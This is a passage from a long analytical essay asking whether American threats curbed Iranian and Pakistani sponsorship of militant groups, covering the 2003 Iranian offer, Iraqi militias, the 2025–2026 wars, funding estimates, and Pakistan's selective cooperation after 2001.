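In May 2003, a few weeks after American troops took Baghdad, Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, sent the State Department a document that proposed to settle every dispute between Iran and the United States. According to The Nation's *Is the Bush Administration Lying About Iran?*, Iran offered to be open about its nuclear programme, help stabilise Iraq, take "decisive action" against al-Qaida members on its soil, end material support for Palestinian opposition groups and disarm Hezbollah. A former American official interviewed for Frontline's *Showdown With Iran* described the Hezbollah offer more loosely, as an end to military support and an effort to turn the group into a political and social organisation. In return, Iran wanted an end to sanctions, among other things.

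This date fits the deterrence interpretation better than any other, because American forces were on Iran's eastern and western borders and nobody yet knew how long the war in Iraq would occupy them.

Whether the document came from the Iranian government is disputed. The former official told Frontline that, according to the ambassador, a senior figure in the Iranian foreign ministry had called the text fully authorised and said that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had seen it. Middle East Forum's *The Guldimann Memorandum* calls the story a fraud. The forum's *About that 2003 Iran ‘Grand Bargain’* accepts that the ambassador delivered a paper but suspects that he invented it. Dobbins told the Washington Institute that the administration treated the document as lacking authority. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's May 2003 Offer* (2006) traces the story from a Financial Times report in July 2003 to the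 full text, which the blog obtained only three years later and hesitated to vouch for. The Hudson Institute compares the fax to a Rorschach test, because people's views of it depend on whether they already believed that a bargain with Iran was possible.

Even a genuine offer would show only what Iran was willing to discuss. Washington never tested it, and Iran went on supporting Hezbollah and Hamas. If the document was real, fear of invasion made Iran willing to discuss sponsorship, and the subject was dropped because Washington did not reply, as the conditional reading would predict. If it was Guldimann's own work, Iran did not move on sponsorship even in the months when the doctrine was most frightening.

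### Al-Qaida members in Iran

The promise to act against al-Qaida concerned people already in Iran. When the Taliban fell, many al-Qaida members and some of bin Laden's relatives fled there. Iran deported a large number and detained several leaders, but it did not hand the leaders over to the United States. According to American accounts, Iran hoped to exchange them for members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group with camps in Iraq.

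Iran had its own reasons to jail these men, so the arrests are poor evidence that the American threat worked. Al-Qaida regards Shiites as infidels and Iran as a mortal enemy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s ‘Axis of Resistance’*. Keeping the prisoners looks more like hedging, since they might be useful later. Bush's wording did not cover a government that jailed terrorists but refused to surrender them.

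### Arms for the Iraqi militias

From about 2004 the Quds Force, the Revolutionary Guards' foreign arm, supplied Shiite militias in Iraq with training, money and weapons. The most feared of these weapons was the explosively formed penetrator, a roadside bomb that fires a copper slug through a vehicle's armour. Iran's support for groups killing Americans thus grew soon after the United States had shown in neighbouring Iraq that it could overthrow a hostile regime.

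The Pentagon holds the Quds Force's commander, Qasem Soleimani, partly responsible for the deaths of hundreds of American troops. Figures that US Central Command released in 2015 attributed 196 American deaths between late 2005 and 2011 to explosively formed penetrators alone. In April 2019 the Pentagon gave a total of at least 603 for 2003 to 2011, which included deaths from other bombs, rockets, mortars, snipers and small arms in attacks by Iranian-backed militias. Because this total is based on who carried out an attack, it covers some attacks that the militias might have made without Iranian help. The Pentagon released the figure in the same month that President Donald Trump's administration designated the Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organisation, when officials had a reason to prefer a larger number.

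The backfire and deterrence readings both predicted this rise. Iran may have feared that it was next, or grown bolder once the occupation tied down American forces. Long War Journal's *Iraqi Shiite militias claim attacks on US bases* (2026) traces the militias to the power vacuum and sectarian war that followed the invasion, so opportunity also explains much of the rise.

In 2014 many of the militias joined the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella organization that the Iraqi state funds, to fight the Islamic State. According to Shafaq News' *Iran calls for a response without borders*, the factions closest to Iran still keep their own chains of command, and their political wings and allies hold 60 to 70 of the 329 seats in parliament. Militias that draw Iraqi state salaries and win Iraqi votes need less from Tehran, so a fall in Iranian spending on them would not mean that Iran had stopped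 sponsoring them.

### Killing Soleimani, and the lull of 2024

In late December 2019, rockets killed an American contractor in northern Iraq. A week later, on January 3, 2020, an American drone killed Soleimani and several militia commanders near Baghdad airport. Esmail Qaani took over the Quds Force and its clients. Five days after the strike, Iran fired ballistic missiles at a base that housed American troops, and in March rockets killed two Americans and a Briton at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad. Deadly attacks thus continued after Soleimani's death.

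The clearest pause came four years later. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza, Iraqi militias began firing on American bases again. *Attacks on US troops in Iraq and Syria climb to 130* (Myers 2024) gives the total as of January 11, an average of about three attacks every two days since mid-October. On January 28 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. On February 2 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Within days the attacks almost stopped, and they stayed rare for months.

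The bombing is harder to credit for the militias' restraint because Kataib Hezbollah, one of the strongest of them, announced on January 30, three days before the bombing, that it was suspending operations against American forces. President Joe Biden had already promised to respond, so the expectation of punishment may have had more effect than the punishment itself. The militia said instead that it wanted to spare the Iraqi government embarrassment. Baghdad had also just opened talks with Washington about the future of the American mission, and a group that wanted the Americans to leave had reason to halt its attacks during those talks.

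This is still the best example of the United States deterring attacks by Iran's clients. It stopped one kind of attack after the attackers had killed Americans, and both sides knew that killing Americans would bring a heavier reply. It did not end Iran's sponsorship, so it was at most the partial deterrence that Trager and Zagorcheva describe.

### The twelve days of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later, and a ceasefire followed on June 24. Iran's clients, which were supposed to deter such an attack, mostly stayed out of the fighting.

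The Houthis are the most informative case because they could have fought. They had spent much of the previous two years firing at ships in the Red Sea, and some of their leaders declared their truce with the United States over, but shipping continued as normal. Maysaa Shuja al-Deen, a specialist on the movement, told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had either not asked the Houthis to join in or had ordered them to stand down, to prevent a larger American intervention. If she is right, fear of American force restrained a sponsor whose client was willing and able to fight, though only for the length of the crisis.

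Accounts differ on whether Iraqi factions attacked Israel. Emad al-Musafer, an analyst close to the Shiite parties that dominate Iraqi politics, told Shafaq News that the factions attacked neither American bases nor Israel. A militia commander whom Reuters identified only by initials said that the Guards had instructed his group to retaliate and that it had fired drones towards Israel, but he did not claim any attack on Americans. Al-Musafer had an interest in presenting the factions as restrained, whereas the commander spoke against his own interest, so the commander's account is perhaps more believable.

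Hezbollah's restraint is harder to interpret. Israel had killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and devastated its command in 2024. According to a Stimson Center analysis, each of Iran's allies also risked a backlash at home if it dragged its people into a war for Tehran's sake. The analysis also cites Israel's killing of Guards commanders, but it wrongly includes Qaani among the dead. He was still running the Quds Force in November 2026. Exhaustion alone cannot explain Hezbollah's restraint, because it went to war nine months later, when it was still far weaker than before 2024.

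### The attack of February 28, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, killing Khamenei and others. Trump said in announcing it that Iran had "armed, trained and funded terrorist militias" from Lebanon to Yemen, and that they would no longer be able to attack American forces. Sponsorship had been a side issue in the June 2025 bombing but was now one of the stated grounds for war.

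The militias in Iraq had been fairly quiet for months. Ynet's *Pro-Iran militias in Iraq return to the battlefield* noted that one channel they had used to publish claims had posted nothing since November 2024. Then the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, a name used by several of the militias, claimed 21 operations on March 1, 28 on March 2 and 27 on March 3. By March 11 it had claimed 291 operations in twelve days and said it had killed 13 Americans, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq’s Islamic Resistance* (2026).

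These numbers may be unreliable. Local media confirmed explosions at Erbil airport and near a base in Baghdad, according to Long War Journal, but nobody confirmed a claimed drone attack on a hotel. An Iranian missile in Kuwait reportedly killed the six Americans whose deaths Central Command had announced by early March. The totals are also hard to reconcile. Shafaq News' *Iraq’s Islamic Resistance claims 27 attacks on US bases* (2026), published on March 21, put the total since February 28 at nearly 300, but at the earlier pace of 24 a day it should have passed 500. The later figure may cover only Iraq, or it may be an old count that was repeated. Iraqi security officials told Reuters in March of only a "handful" of attacks with outmoded weapons.

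An outside count suggests that the violence was real but not very lethal. Community Peacemaker Teams, a group that monitors Iraqi Kurdistan, recorded 751 Iran-linked attacks there in three months, or about eight a day (*Three months of Iran-linked attacks on the Kurdistan Region of Iraq* (2026)). They killed 22 people, about one for every 34 attacks, and injured 112. The total includes Iran's own missile and drone attacks, so it is not a count of militia attacks alone.

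Attacks increased after the bombing, however one treats the claims. The threat of an American attack had given Iran and its clients a reason for restraint in June 2025, and the attack removed much of that reason. Al-Musafer described this at a more local level, saying that the factions joined in once their own sites and commanders had been hit.

Hezbollah entered the war on March 2, after assuring the speaker of Lebanon's parliament that it would not. Israel has since occupied a large part of southern Lebanon up to the Litani River and destroyed Shiite villages there. *Hezbollah is betting its future on Iran* (2026), an opinion article in The National, argues that Guards officers have in effect led the group since Nasrallah's death. If so, Iran's sponsorship of Hezbollah moved up the scale from contact through coordination to control while under attack. The evidence for direct command is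 circumstantial.

The Houthis stayed out of the war at first. In the summer they opened their own front against Saudi Arabia, firing missiles at two oil complexes and attacking tankers, Ebrahim reported for CNN in *Iran’s allied militias prove their value in Tehran’s widening war*. Saudi Arabia had long restricted the airport in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, and the Houthis wanted to reopen it. One analyst told Ebrahim that they were probably the most independent of Iran's allies. Their campaign helps Tehran, but it is weak evidence that Tehran ordered it.

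### Truce in Iraq, blockade at sea

By late June the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum of understanding and begun talks in Switzerland on ending the war, though strikes continued during the talks (Shalvey 2026, in *US-Iran talks still planned despite strikes*). A key Iranian condition was an end to Israeli attacks in southern Lebanon. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, later wrote to Hezbollah's leader that defending the group remained one of Iran's strategic policies.

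The American-led coalition in Iraq ended its mission on September 30. Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi then opened a 90-day period in which the factions halt attacks and receive guarantees that American forces will not strike them. This period is the first step of a plan to bring the factions' weapons under state control by June 30, 2027. Shafaq News found no reported attacks on American sites between October 1 and early November.

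The arrangement combines a limited demand with a stated assurance, as the conditional reading requires, and the attacks stopped. But much of what the factions had been attacking had just left the country, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have a year earlier. They have kept their weapons, and a source close to al-Zaidi described talks about the weapons as nearly deadlocked. The bargain is also between Baghdad and the militias, so it does not oblige Iran to stop supporting any group.

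Elsewhere Iran talked of a response without borders but seems to have acted more cautiously. Al Arabiya, a Saudi-owned broadcaster, reported that Tehran had told Hezbollah to stay out of any renewed war. Iran's embassy reportedly denied this. Hezbollah broke an assurance it had given before March, which is a reason not to rely on the report.

On December 1 Trump said about a settlement, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." He preferred to continue the naval blockade of Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. Iranian officials answered that they had plans to break the blockade and that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would.

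### What Iran pays

Iran publishes no accounts of its aid to these groups. The figures come from its enemies.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Over $1 billion a year for all groups, perhaps $100 million of it for Palestinian groups | The department uses such figures to argue for pressure on Iran |
| US Treasury, November 2025 | Over $1 billion to Hezbollah since January 2025 | The Treasury published it while announcing sanctions |
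| Israeli military official, April 2026 | For 2025, $2 billion to Hezbollah, twice the earlier level; hundreds of millions each to Palestinian groups and the Houthis; tens of millions to Iraqi militias | He spoke in wartime, days after Israel had bombed the headquarters he was describing |

The Israeli claim of $2 billion, reported in Lappin's *Can Tehran still massively finance its terror proxies?*, would be remarkable if true. The official put Iran's whole budget for the year to March 2026 at about $59 billion and its defence budget at $16 billion. The claimed sum would be 3.4 percent of the whole budget and an eighth of the defence budget, although the Guards also sell oil on their own account and may not have taken the money from the budget. The Treasury's figure implies a rate nearer $1.2 billion a year. The two figures might be compatible if the Treasury was tracking cash and the Israelis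 included weapons, but neither has explained how it reached its figure.

All the estimates indicate large and continuing support, with no sign that threats had reduced it by 2025. It is less clear whether attacking Iran increased it. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, told CNN that after its enemies attacked it, Iran reinvested in its "forward defense" through allied groups rather than abandoning it. A doubling in 2025 seems to support him, but Iran may have decided on the increase before it was bombed in June. The annual total does not separate the months before the attack from those after, and Hezbollah had needed money since its defeat in 2024 to pay families, rebuild and replace weapons.

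Evidence for 2026 is limited. Naharnet's *US sanctions financial entities and individuals allegedly linked to Hezbollah* (2026) reports that in September the Treasury said the Quds Force was still passing oil money to Hezbollah through exchange houses. In November the Treasury accused two Lebanese brothers of moving gold and cash for Hezbollah through Lebanon and Turkey. Shafaq News' *US targets alleged Hezbollah gold, cash smuggling network* (2026) adds that in February 2025 police at Beirut airport caught a courier linked to one of the brothers with $2.5 million in his hand luggage.

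Iran's resources are shrinking. In late November the rial fell to about 3 million to the dollar, and Tehran prepared to ration electricity, according to Fakti's *Iran threatens the US with new strikes as talks stall*. The militia commander who spoke to Reuters said his group had received no new weapons since June 2025. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired Israeli general, expects Tehran to put its clients first even in hardship but thinks it may have to give them less. If aid falls in 2027, poverty and the blockade will be the obvious explanation. A deterred government would withhold support even when it could afford it, and Iran has shown no sign of doing that.

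### Why Iran did not stop

Iran may have continued its sponsorship because it did not believe the threat. This is plausible for the years after 2004, when the American army was occupied in Iraq and Afghanistan and Iran could arm militias without being attacked on its own soil. It is less plausible after Soleimani's death, and after the bombing of June 2025 Iran could no longer doubt that the United States would use force against it. But the bombing was aimed at nuclear sites, so Iran could still have doubted that sponsoring militants would provoke an attack. Trump's announcement in February 2026 removed that ambiguity, and Iran's support has continued since.

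Another explanation is that compliance offered no safety. Iran had the experience of 2002, possibly that of 2003, and later the example of Qaddafi. If Iran had dropped Hezbollah, Washington's demands about its nuclear programme would have remained, and Israel could still have attacked regardless of what Washington promised. By 2026, according to CNN, Israel was killing Iranian leaders in the hope of bringing down the regime, an aim that no concession on militant groups would satisfy. Trump's remark in December removed even the prospect of a bargain. The weakness of this explanation is that Iran never stopped arming its clients long enough to find out what it would get in return.

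The third explanation is that the groups were themselves Iran's deterrent. On this view Washington was asking Iran to disarm in front of an enemy. The effect on the compliance condition is striking. Suppose that the groups frighten off some attackers, so that keeping them leaves Iran with a 20 percent chance of attack and giving them up raises it to 30 percent. With C, the cost of an attack, at 100, the punishment that Iran avoids by complying is

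(0.20 − 0.30) × 100 = −10

The figures are invented, but the negative result matters because it means compliance makes Iran less safe. If the threatened attack becomes twice as destructive, the result falls to −20, so a heavier threat strengthens the case for keeping the militias.

Parsi argues that the deterrent worked for more than two decades and that Iran "paid the price" only after Israel had weakened its allies. The order of events supports him, since Israel broke Hezbollah's command in 2024 and attacked Iran in 2025. Parsi is also a participant in these debates. He has long argued for a settlement with Tehran, and he promoted the 2003 offer in his book *Treacherous Alliance*, which The Forward's *Book Reveals Details of Iran’s Diplomatic Outreach to Israel* describes. During those two decades, American leaders reluctant to launch another invasion after Iraq might have left Iran alone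 even without the deterrent.

Thomas Juneau, a specialist on Iran at the University of Ottawa, draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. People had assumed a "mutual balance of terror", he told Daragahi, but the groups did not deter the United States and Israel from going to war against the groups themselves. They were a weak deterrent because Iran's enemies could dismantle them first. Arab News' *Iran's role in Arab allies' underground warfighting* describes the centre of Iran's deterrence as its missile force, which it began building in the 1980s and later hid in tunnels. In the present war, Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz has probably given it more leverage than any militia. The groups also helped bring on the attack they were meant to prevent, since Trump cited them as a reason for it.

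Juneau's evidence shows that the deterrent failed, but not that Iran misjudged what would happen if it gave the deterrent up. Suppose Iran now faces a 45 percent chance of attack with the weakened groups and expects a 40 percent chance without them. Giving them up would be worth 5 to Iran, far less than the 18 that keeping them was worth in the earlier examples. Iran can therefore keep paying for militias that no longer protect it much, so long as it expects its enemies to attack even if it drops the militias.

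## Pakistan: cooperation against some groups, shelter for others

Pakistan agreed to American demands within three days of September 11. It then helped capture hundreds of al-Qaida members while leaders of the Afghan Taliban, who were fighting American troops, lived on its territory. Whether the threat worked on Pakistan depends on how much partial compliance counts. Strictly, this is a case of compellence rather than deterrence, because Pakistan was already the Taliban's main backer. In March 2000 a confidential source told American diplomats that Pakistan would "always support the Taliban", according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2010), a research group in Washington, obtained from the government. The source's reason was that dropping the Taliban could start a rebellion among Pashtuns on Pakistan's side of the border.

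### The demands of September 2001

Mahmud Ahmed, head of the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence agency, was in Washington during the attacks. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, gave him a "stark choice" the next day, according to a cable released by the National Security Archive. On September 13 Armitage made seven demands. Pakistan was to stop al-Qaida at its borders, open its airspace, give American forces access to ports and bases, share intelligence, condemn terrorism and cut off fuel and recruits to the Taliban. It was also to break relations with the Taliban and help destroy bin Laden if the evidence implicated him and the Taliban still sheltered him. None of the demands mentioned the groups that Pakistan backed against India in Kashmir.

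Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan, accepted on September 14. He later wrote that he had "war-gamed the United States as an adversary" and concluded that Pakistan would lose its army and its economy. Oneindia's *Musharraf figured fighting US suicidal after 9/11* (2006) reports that he also expected the Americans to go after Pakistan's nuclear weapons and accept an Indian offer of bases. He thought India might then attack in Kashmir or have the ceasefire line there made permanent.

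Musharraf had said something similar at the time. In a televised address on September 19, 2001, translated by MEMRI, he said a wrong decision would harm Pakistan's sovereignty, its economy, its nuclear and missile forces, and the Kashmir cause. He was giving up the Taliban partly to protect that cause, for which he kept supporting other militant groups.

Musharraf and Armitage dispute the best-known part of the story. Musharraf said in 2006 that Armitage had told Mahmud to expect bombing "back to the Stone Age" if Pakistan chose the terrorists. In WUSF's *Armitage Denies Making Stone Age Threat* (2006), Armitage replied that he had no authority to threaten force. He also told a radio interviewer that the official record supported him, according to CBS News' *Armitage Refutes Musharraf's Claim*. UPI (2006) blamed Mahmud, saying he had exaggerated the ultimatum in the hope that Musharraf would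 refuse it. That motive is hard to believe, since a harsher threat gave Musharraf more reason to give in.

The exact words may not matter much. Musharraf insists in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that Armitage's language "had nothing to do with my decision" and that he acted from self-interest. He had reasons both to publicise the threat and to play it down, because he wanted Pakistanis to believe that he had little choice and that nobody had bullied him. But his self-interest included avoiding an American attack, so his account supports the view that the threat worked. Rewards worked alongside the threat. By mid-November the United States had lifted sanctions, and its embassy reported that planned aid had risen from about $75 million to well over $1 billion.

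Musharraf and the Americans also disagree about what he accepted. The embassy reported that he agreed "without conditions", though he said some points needed clarification. In his 2006 memoir, he says he refused blanket flight rights and the use of ports, and offered a narrow air corridor and two airfields for logistics. Both accounts could be true if he agreed in principle and bargained afterwards. By 2006 he was also answering critics who said he had surrendered at once.

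### Al-Qaida

Musharraf wrote in 2006 that Pakistan had captured 689 al-Qaida members and handed 369 of them to the United States. In March 2002 Pakistani agents raided thirteen sites in one night and caught Abu Zubaydah, a senior recruiter. A year later they caught Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. The CIA helped locate some of the men and paid millions of dollars in bounties.

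The timing of both arrests supports American pressure as the explanation. They came before December 2003, when militants tied to al-Qaida tried twice to kill Musharraf, so they could not have been revenge for those attempts. But militants had begun attacking foreigners and Christians in Pakistan in 2002, which gave Musharraf his own reason to act. Al-Qaida was also worth much less to Pakistan than the Taliban were.

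By 2008, Byman noted, captures of senior al-Qaida figures had dried up, although most observers believed the group had rebuilt its core in Pakistan. Bin Laden had by then lived for several years in Abbottabad, a garrison town near Pakistan's military academy. In his memoir, Musharraf guessed that bin Laden was moving back and forth across the Afghan border, and recalled saying, half in jest, that he hoped Pakistani troops would not catch him in Pakistan.

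American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad on May 2, 2011, without warning the Pakistani government. American officials said they had no evidence that Pakistan's senior leaders had known where he was. A Pakistani commission blamed negligence but could not rule out help from individual officials. His presence in Abbottabad shows that cooperation had failed badly, but not that the state was deliberately hiding him.

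### The Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network

In November 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell told President Bush that Musharraf had "abandoned the Taliban" at considerable political risk. But Musharraf had shown reluctance from the start. When he accepted the American demands, he asked whether the United States meant to strike the Taliban as well as bin Laden, and he later pressed the Americans to keep the Northern Alliance out of Kabul.

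The Taliban regrouped in Pakistan after their defeat. Ronald Neumann, the American ambassador in Kabul, attributed their resurgence in 2005 to four years of sanctuary there. Musharraf acknowledged in August 2007 that Afghan militants were getting support from Pakistani soil (National Security Archive, 2007). According to Byman, Pakistan arrested only junior Taliban members, and only under great pressure.

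Pakistan did capture Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's second-in-command, in 2010. Because he had been in contact with the Afghan government, some observers suspected that Pakistan wanted to stop peace talks it did not control. Pakistan freed him in 2018, when Washington wanted to negotiate with the Taliban.

The Haqqani network, a Taliban faction based in Pakistan's tribal areas, carried out some of the deadliest attacks in Kabul. In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, told the Senate that the network acted as a "veritable arm" of the ISI. Pakistan denied it. In 2014 the Pakistani army began a large offensive in North Waziristan, the network's home district, but American officials were not satisfied that it had targeted the Haqqanis.

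In late 2018 President Trump asked Pakistan to help bring the Taliban to talks, and Washington credited it with doing so. But in July 2021 the Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that Pakistan's alleged "double game" of supporting the talks while sheltering the Taliban had not ended. The Taliban took Kabul a month later. Pakistan's help with the talks is weak evidence of a change in policy, because in September 2001 Mahmud had already urged the Americans to negotiate with the Taliban.

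### Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed

Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed fight Indian rule in Kashmir. India blamed them for an attack on its parliament in December 2001 and moved hundreds of thousands of troops to the border. On January 12, 2002, Musharraf announced a ban on both groups. In his address, as published by the Acronym Institute, he described a campaign against extremism that he had begun when he took power in 1999. The United States was also pressing him, but the Indian army was the more immediate danger.

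The ban had little lasting effect because both groups continued under other names. In November 2008 Lashkar gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai. Pakistan soon arrested the group's operations chief, Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, but he left jail on bail in 2015.

Breaking with these groups carried risks. Pakistan detained Jaish's leader, Masood Azhar, in January 2002. According to Musharraf, Azhar feared that Pakistan would hand him to India, so he told his deputies to organise attacks that would show the group's power. Azhar then called off the attacks, but one follower refused to obey, left Jaish and recruited his own men. They attacked Christian targets in Pakistan, including a school and a hospital. Musharraf's account helps justify his own caution, but it illustrates what K, the cost of breaking with a group, can involve.

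### The Pakistani Taliban

The Pakistani Taliban, an alliance formed in 2007, fights the Pakistani state. The army attacked it in the Swat valley and South Waziristan in 2009 and in North Waziristan from June 2014. In December 2014 the group's gunmen killed about 150 people, most of them children, at an army-run school in Peshawar. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif then promised to stop distinguishing between "good" and "bad" Taliban. The Congressional Research Service later reported that many analysts thought the security services still made such distinctions and kept supportive ties with Afghan insurgents and anti-India groups.

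Pakistan had enough reason to fight this group without any American threat. Pakistan's campaigns against it have not brought lasting security, partly because the Taliban government in Kabul now shelters the group. Militant attacks in Pakistan rose by 17 percent in 2023, the third consecutive annual increase, according to figures in Arab News' *US acknowledges Pakistan’s anti-terror financing efforts in 2023*.

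| Group | What Pakistan did | Pressure that came first | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaida | Captured 689 members by its own count | American ultimatum, September 2001 | Partly; senior arrests had dried up by 2008 |
| Afghan Taliban, including the Haqqani network | Broke with the Taliban government in 2001, then let its leaders regroup | American ultimatum, September 2001 | No |
| Lashkar and Jaish | Banned both in January 2002 | Indian mobilisation, December 2001 | No |
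| Lashkar and Jaish | Jailed several Lashkar leaders, 2020–2022 | International financial monitoring from 2018 | Partly |
| Pakistani Taliban | Fought it in repeated offensives | Attacks inside Pakistan | Yes |

### Two verdicts on one record

American officials long treated the arrests as proof of success. The New York Sun's *Bush ‘Taken Aback’ by Musharraf Comment* noted that Bush had repeatedly praised Pakistan for arresting hundreds of al-Qaida operatives, and in the same month the State Department called Pakistan a "steadfast partner", according to RFE/RL. Defenders of this view can point out that al-Qaida was the group that had attacked the United States. Some of the men Pakistan caught were planning more attacks, and nobody can know how many deaths their arrests prevented. Pakistan also does well by Trager and Zagorcheva's narrower standard, that a threatened sponsor should stay out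 of the largest attacks.

Byman was much harsher in 2008, arguing that Pakistan, rather than Iran, deserved to be called the world's most active state sponsor of terrorism. Neumann had warned that the threat that led to the 2001 American intervention could return unless someone dealt with the Taliban's sanctuary. People who share this view see the arrests as a concession that let Pakistan keep backing the groups that mattered to it.

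The text of the demands supports the critics on one point. Washington had explicitly asked Pakistan to end its support for the Taliban if they kept sheltering bin Laden, so Pakistan's later conduct toward the Taliban was a failure on the doctrine's own terms. Its continued help to Lashkar was a different kind of failure, because Armitage's list did not include that group. The threat did lead to the al-Qaida arrests, although al-Qaida was the group Pakistan lost least by giving up.

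### Why hedging paid

The compliance condition can explain this hedging if Pakistan weighed each group separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C, the harm from punishment, is 100, and that B + K, the value of a group plus what Pakistan would lose by breaking with it, is 10 for al-Qaida, 25 for the Afghan Taliban and 40 for the Kashmir groups. In September 2001 Musharraf might have seen a 40 percent chance of punishment if he refused and a 10 percent chance if he complied. Complying would then reduce the expected harm by 30, enough to make him give up al-Qaida and the Taliban but not the Kashmir groups. If the chance of punishment for refusing later fell to 25 percent, complying would reduce the expected harm by only 15, so Pakistan would keep arresting al-Qaida members but resume sheltering the Taliban.

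Rivalry with India made the other groups valuable to Pakistan. Byman writes that the Kashmir militants tied down large numbers of Indian troops and that the Taliban gave Pakistan leverage in Afghanistan. Musharraf considered the Indian-backed Northern Alliance an enemy that no Pakistani government could favour. Bush recalled in his memoir, as the Deccan Herald reported, that Musharraf accused India of wrongdoing in almost every conversation they had.

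Pakistanis also expected the Americans to leave. In November 2001 the American embassy in Islamabad reported a widespread complaint that Pakistan had helped the United States in Afghanistan twenty years earlier and that America had then walked away. Bush wrote that some in Pakistan wanted "an insurance policy" in case this happened again. In December 2009 President Obama announced that American troops would begin to withdraw in July 2011, which made the prospect more concrete. The Taliban would still be in Afghanistan after the Americans left, so they became more valuable to Pakistan as the departure approached.

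A full break would also have caused problems at home. Byman found that large parts of the population supported the Taliban and the groups fighting in Kashmir, as did the Islamist parties Musharraf relied on. Militants had killed hundreds of soldiers and officials, and morale and discipline were suffering in parts of the army. Byman (2008), in *Terrorism*, adds that states often support militants to keep violence away from their own territory.

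The United States depended on Pakistan for access to landlocked Afghanistan. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2003) observed that Washington could more easily sanction or threaten Libya, Syria or Iran than an ally such as Pakistan. In November 2011, after American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the border, Pakistan closed the supply routes for about seven months. Congress imposed a small penalty by refusing to reimburse Pakistan for its military costs in that period.

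Pakistan's weakness also protected it, because it is hard to punish an ally that might collapse as a result. Musharraf told Bush that sending American troops into combat in Pakistan would probably cause a revolt, bring down his government and put the country's nuclear weapons in extremists' hands. Dawn reports from Bush's memoir that Bush gave way and told Musharraf that Pakistani soldiers would have to take the lead.

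### Incapacity and independent officers

Bush concluded that Musharraf "either would not or could not" keep all his promises. There is good evidence that in some places he could not. A Pakistani military official told the American diplomat Richard Haass in 2002 that border tribes had let the army in during the battle of Tora Bora because American firepower across the border frightened them. Once that fear faded, the army could no longer move freely there. American diplomats who visited Waziristan in 2005 thought the local authorities were committed to driving out foreign fighters and were making unprecedented efforts.

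Pakistan's lack of capacity explains much less about why Taliban leaders found shelter in its cities. A State Department paper for the vice president reported that some Taliban leaders operated "with relative impunity" there and might still have support from the lower ranks of the ISI. Police who were able to raid thirteen al-Qaida hideouts in a single night could presumably have found some of these leaders too.

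The reference to lower ranks suggests that intelligence officers may have acted without orders, a possibility Byman takes seriously. Musharraf replaced Mahmud in October 2001, so he could at least remove the head of the agency. The shelter then continued for two decades under several army chiefs and both military and civilian governments. Officers acting alone may explain particular episodes, but that poorly explains a policy that lasted so long.

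### Aid and its suspension

The United States provided Pakistan with $34.2 billion between fiscal years 2002 and 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019). This included $8.3 billion in security aid and $11.3 billion in economic aid. The remaining $14.6 billion reimbursed Pakistan for supporting American military operations and was not technically aid. Trump left out that distinction in a January 2018 tweet, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, in which he complained that Pakistan had received more than $33 billion in aid.

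For years Washington did not enforce the conditions it attached to aid for Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* (2012) describes a 2009 law that authorised $1.5 billion a year in civilian aid and required annual certification before security aid could go ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration waived the certification requirements in September 2012, and it continued to use such waivers. Pakistan could reasonably conclude that it would be paid whether or not it met the conditions.

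Congress then created a better test, with a specific demand, a clear reward and an automatic penalty. Starting in fiscal year 2015, it tied part of the reimbursements to action against the Haqqani network and barred the administration from waiving the condition. The amounts over four years were $300 million, $350 million, $400 million and $350 million. The administration never certified that Pakistan had done enough, so Pakistan went without as much as $1.4 billion. Either Pakistan valued the network more than the money, or it doubted that anything it did would satisfy Washington.

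Trump suspended security aid to Pakistan in January 2018. According to NDTV (2019), this affected about $790 million in military financing that the United States had not yet committed, some of it dating back to 2001. Pakistani politicians said the United States was making their country a scapegoat for its own failures in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that aid would stay frozen until Pakistan took "decisive and irreversible action" against the groups.

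The freeze had less force than it appeared because total payments had already fallen from $2.2 billion in 2014 to $590 million in 2017. Pakistan still wanted the money, and in April 2023 its ambassador asked for military aid to resume, according to Arab News' *Pakistan seeks resumption of military aid as US pushes for progress* (2023). But the Taliban kept their refuge until they won the war. If the freeze had any effect, it was to encourage Pakistan to help with the talks.

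### Drones and the grey list

American drones struck Pakistan's tribal areas more than 400 times between 2004 and 2018, killing many al-Qaida members and two leaders of the Pakistani Taliban. In 2016 a strike in Balochistan killed Akhtar Mansour, the leader of the Afghan Taliban. The strikes weakened militants without requiring Pakistan to change its policy. For years, Pakistani leaders also privately allowed strikes that they condemned in public. The strikes are therefore poor evidence of coercion. By killing Pakistan's own enemies, they may even have rewarded it for cooperating.

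Financial monitoring produced a clearer change. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, kept Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls from 2018 to October 2022. The listing imposed no sanctions, but it could make banks and investors warier of a country that badly needed foreign loans. If Pakistan stayed on the list, it also risked being moved to the blacklist, which brings stronger measures.

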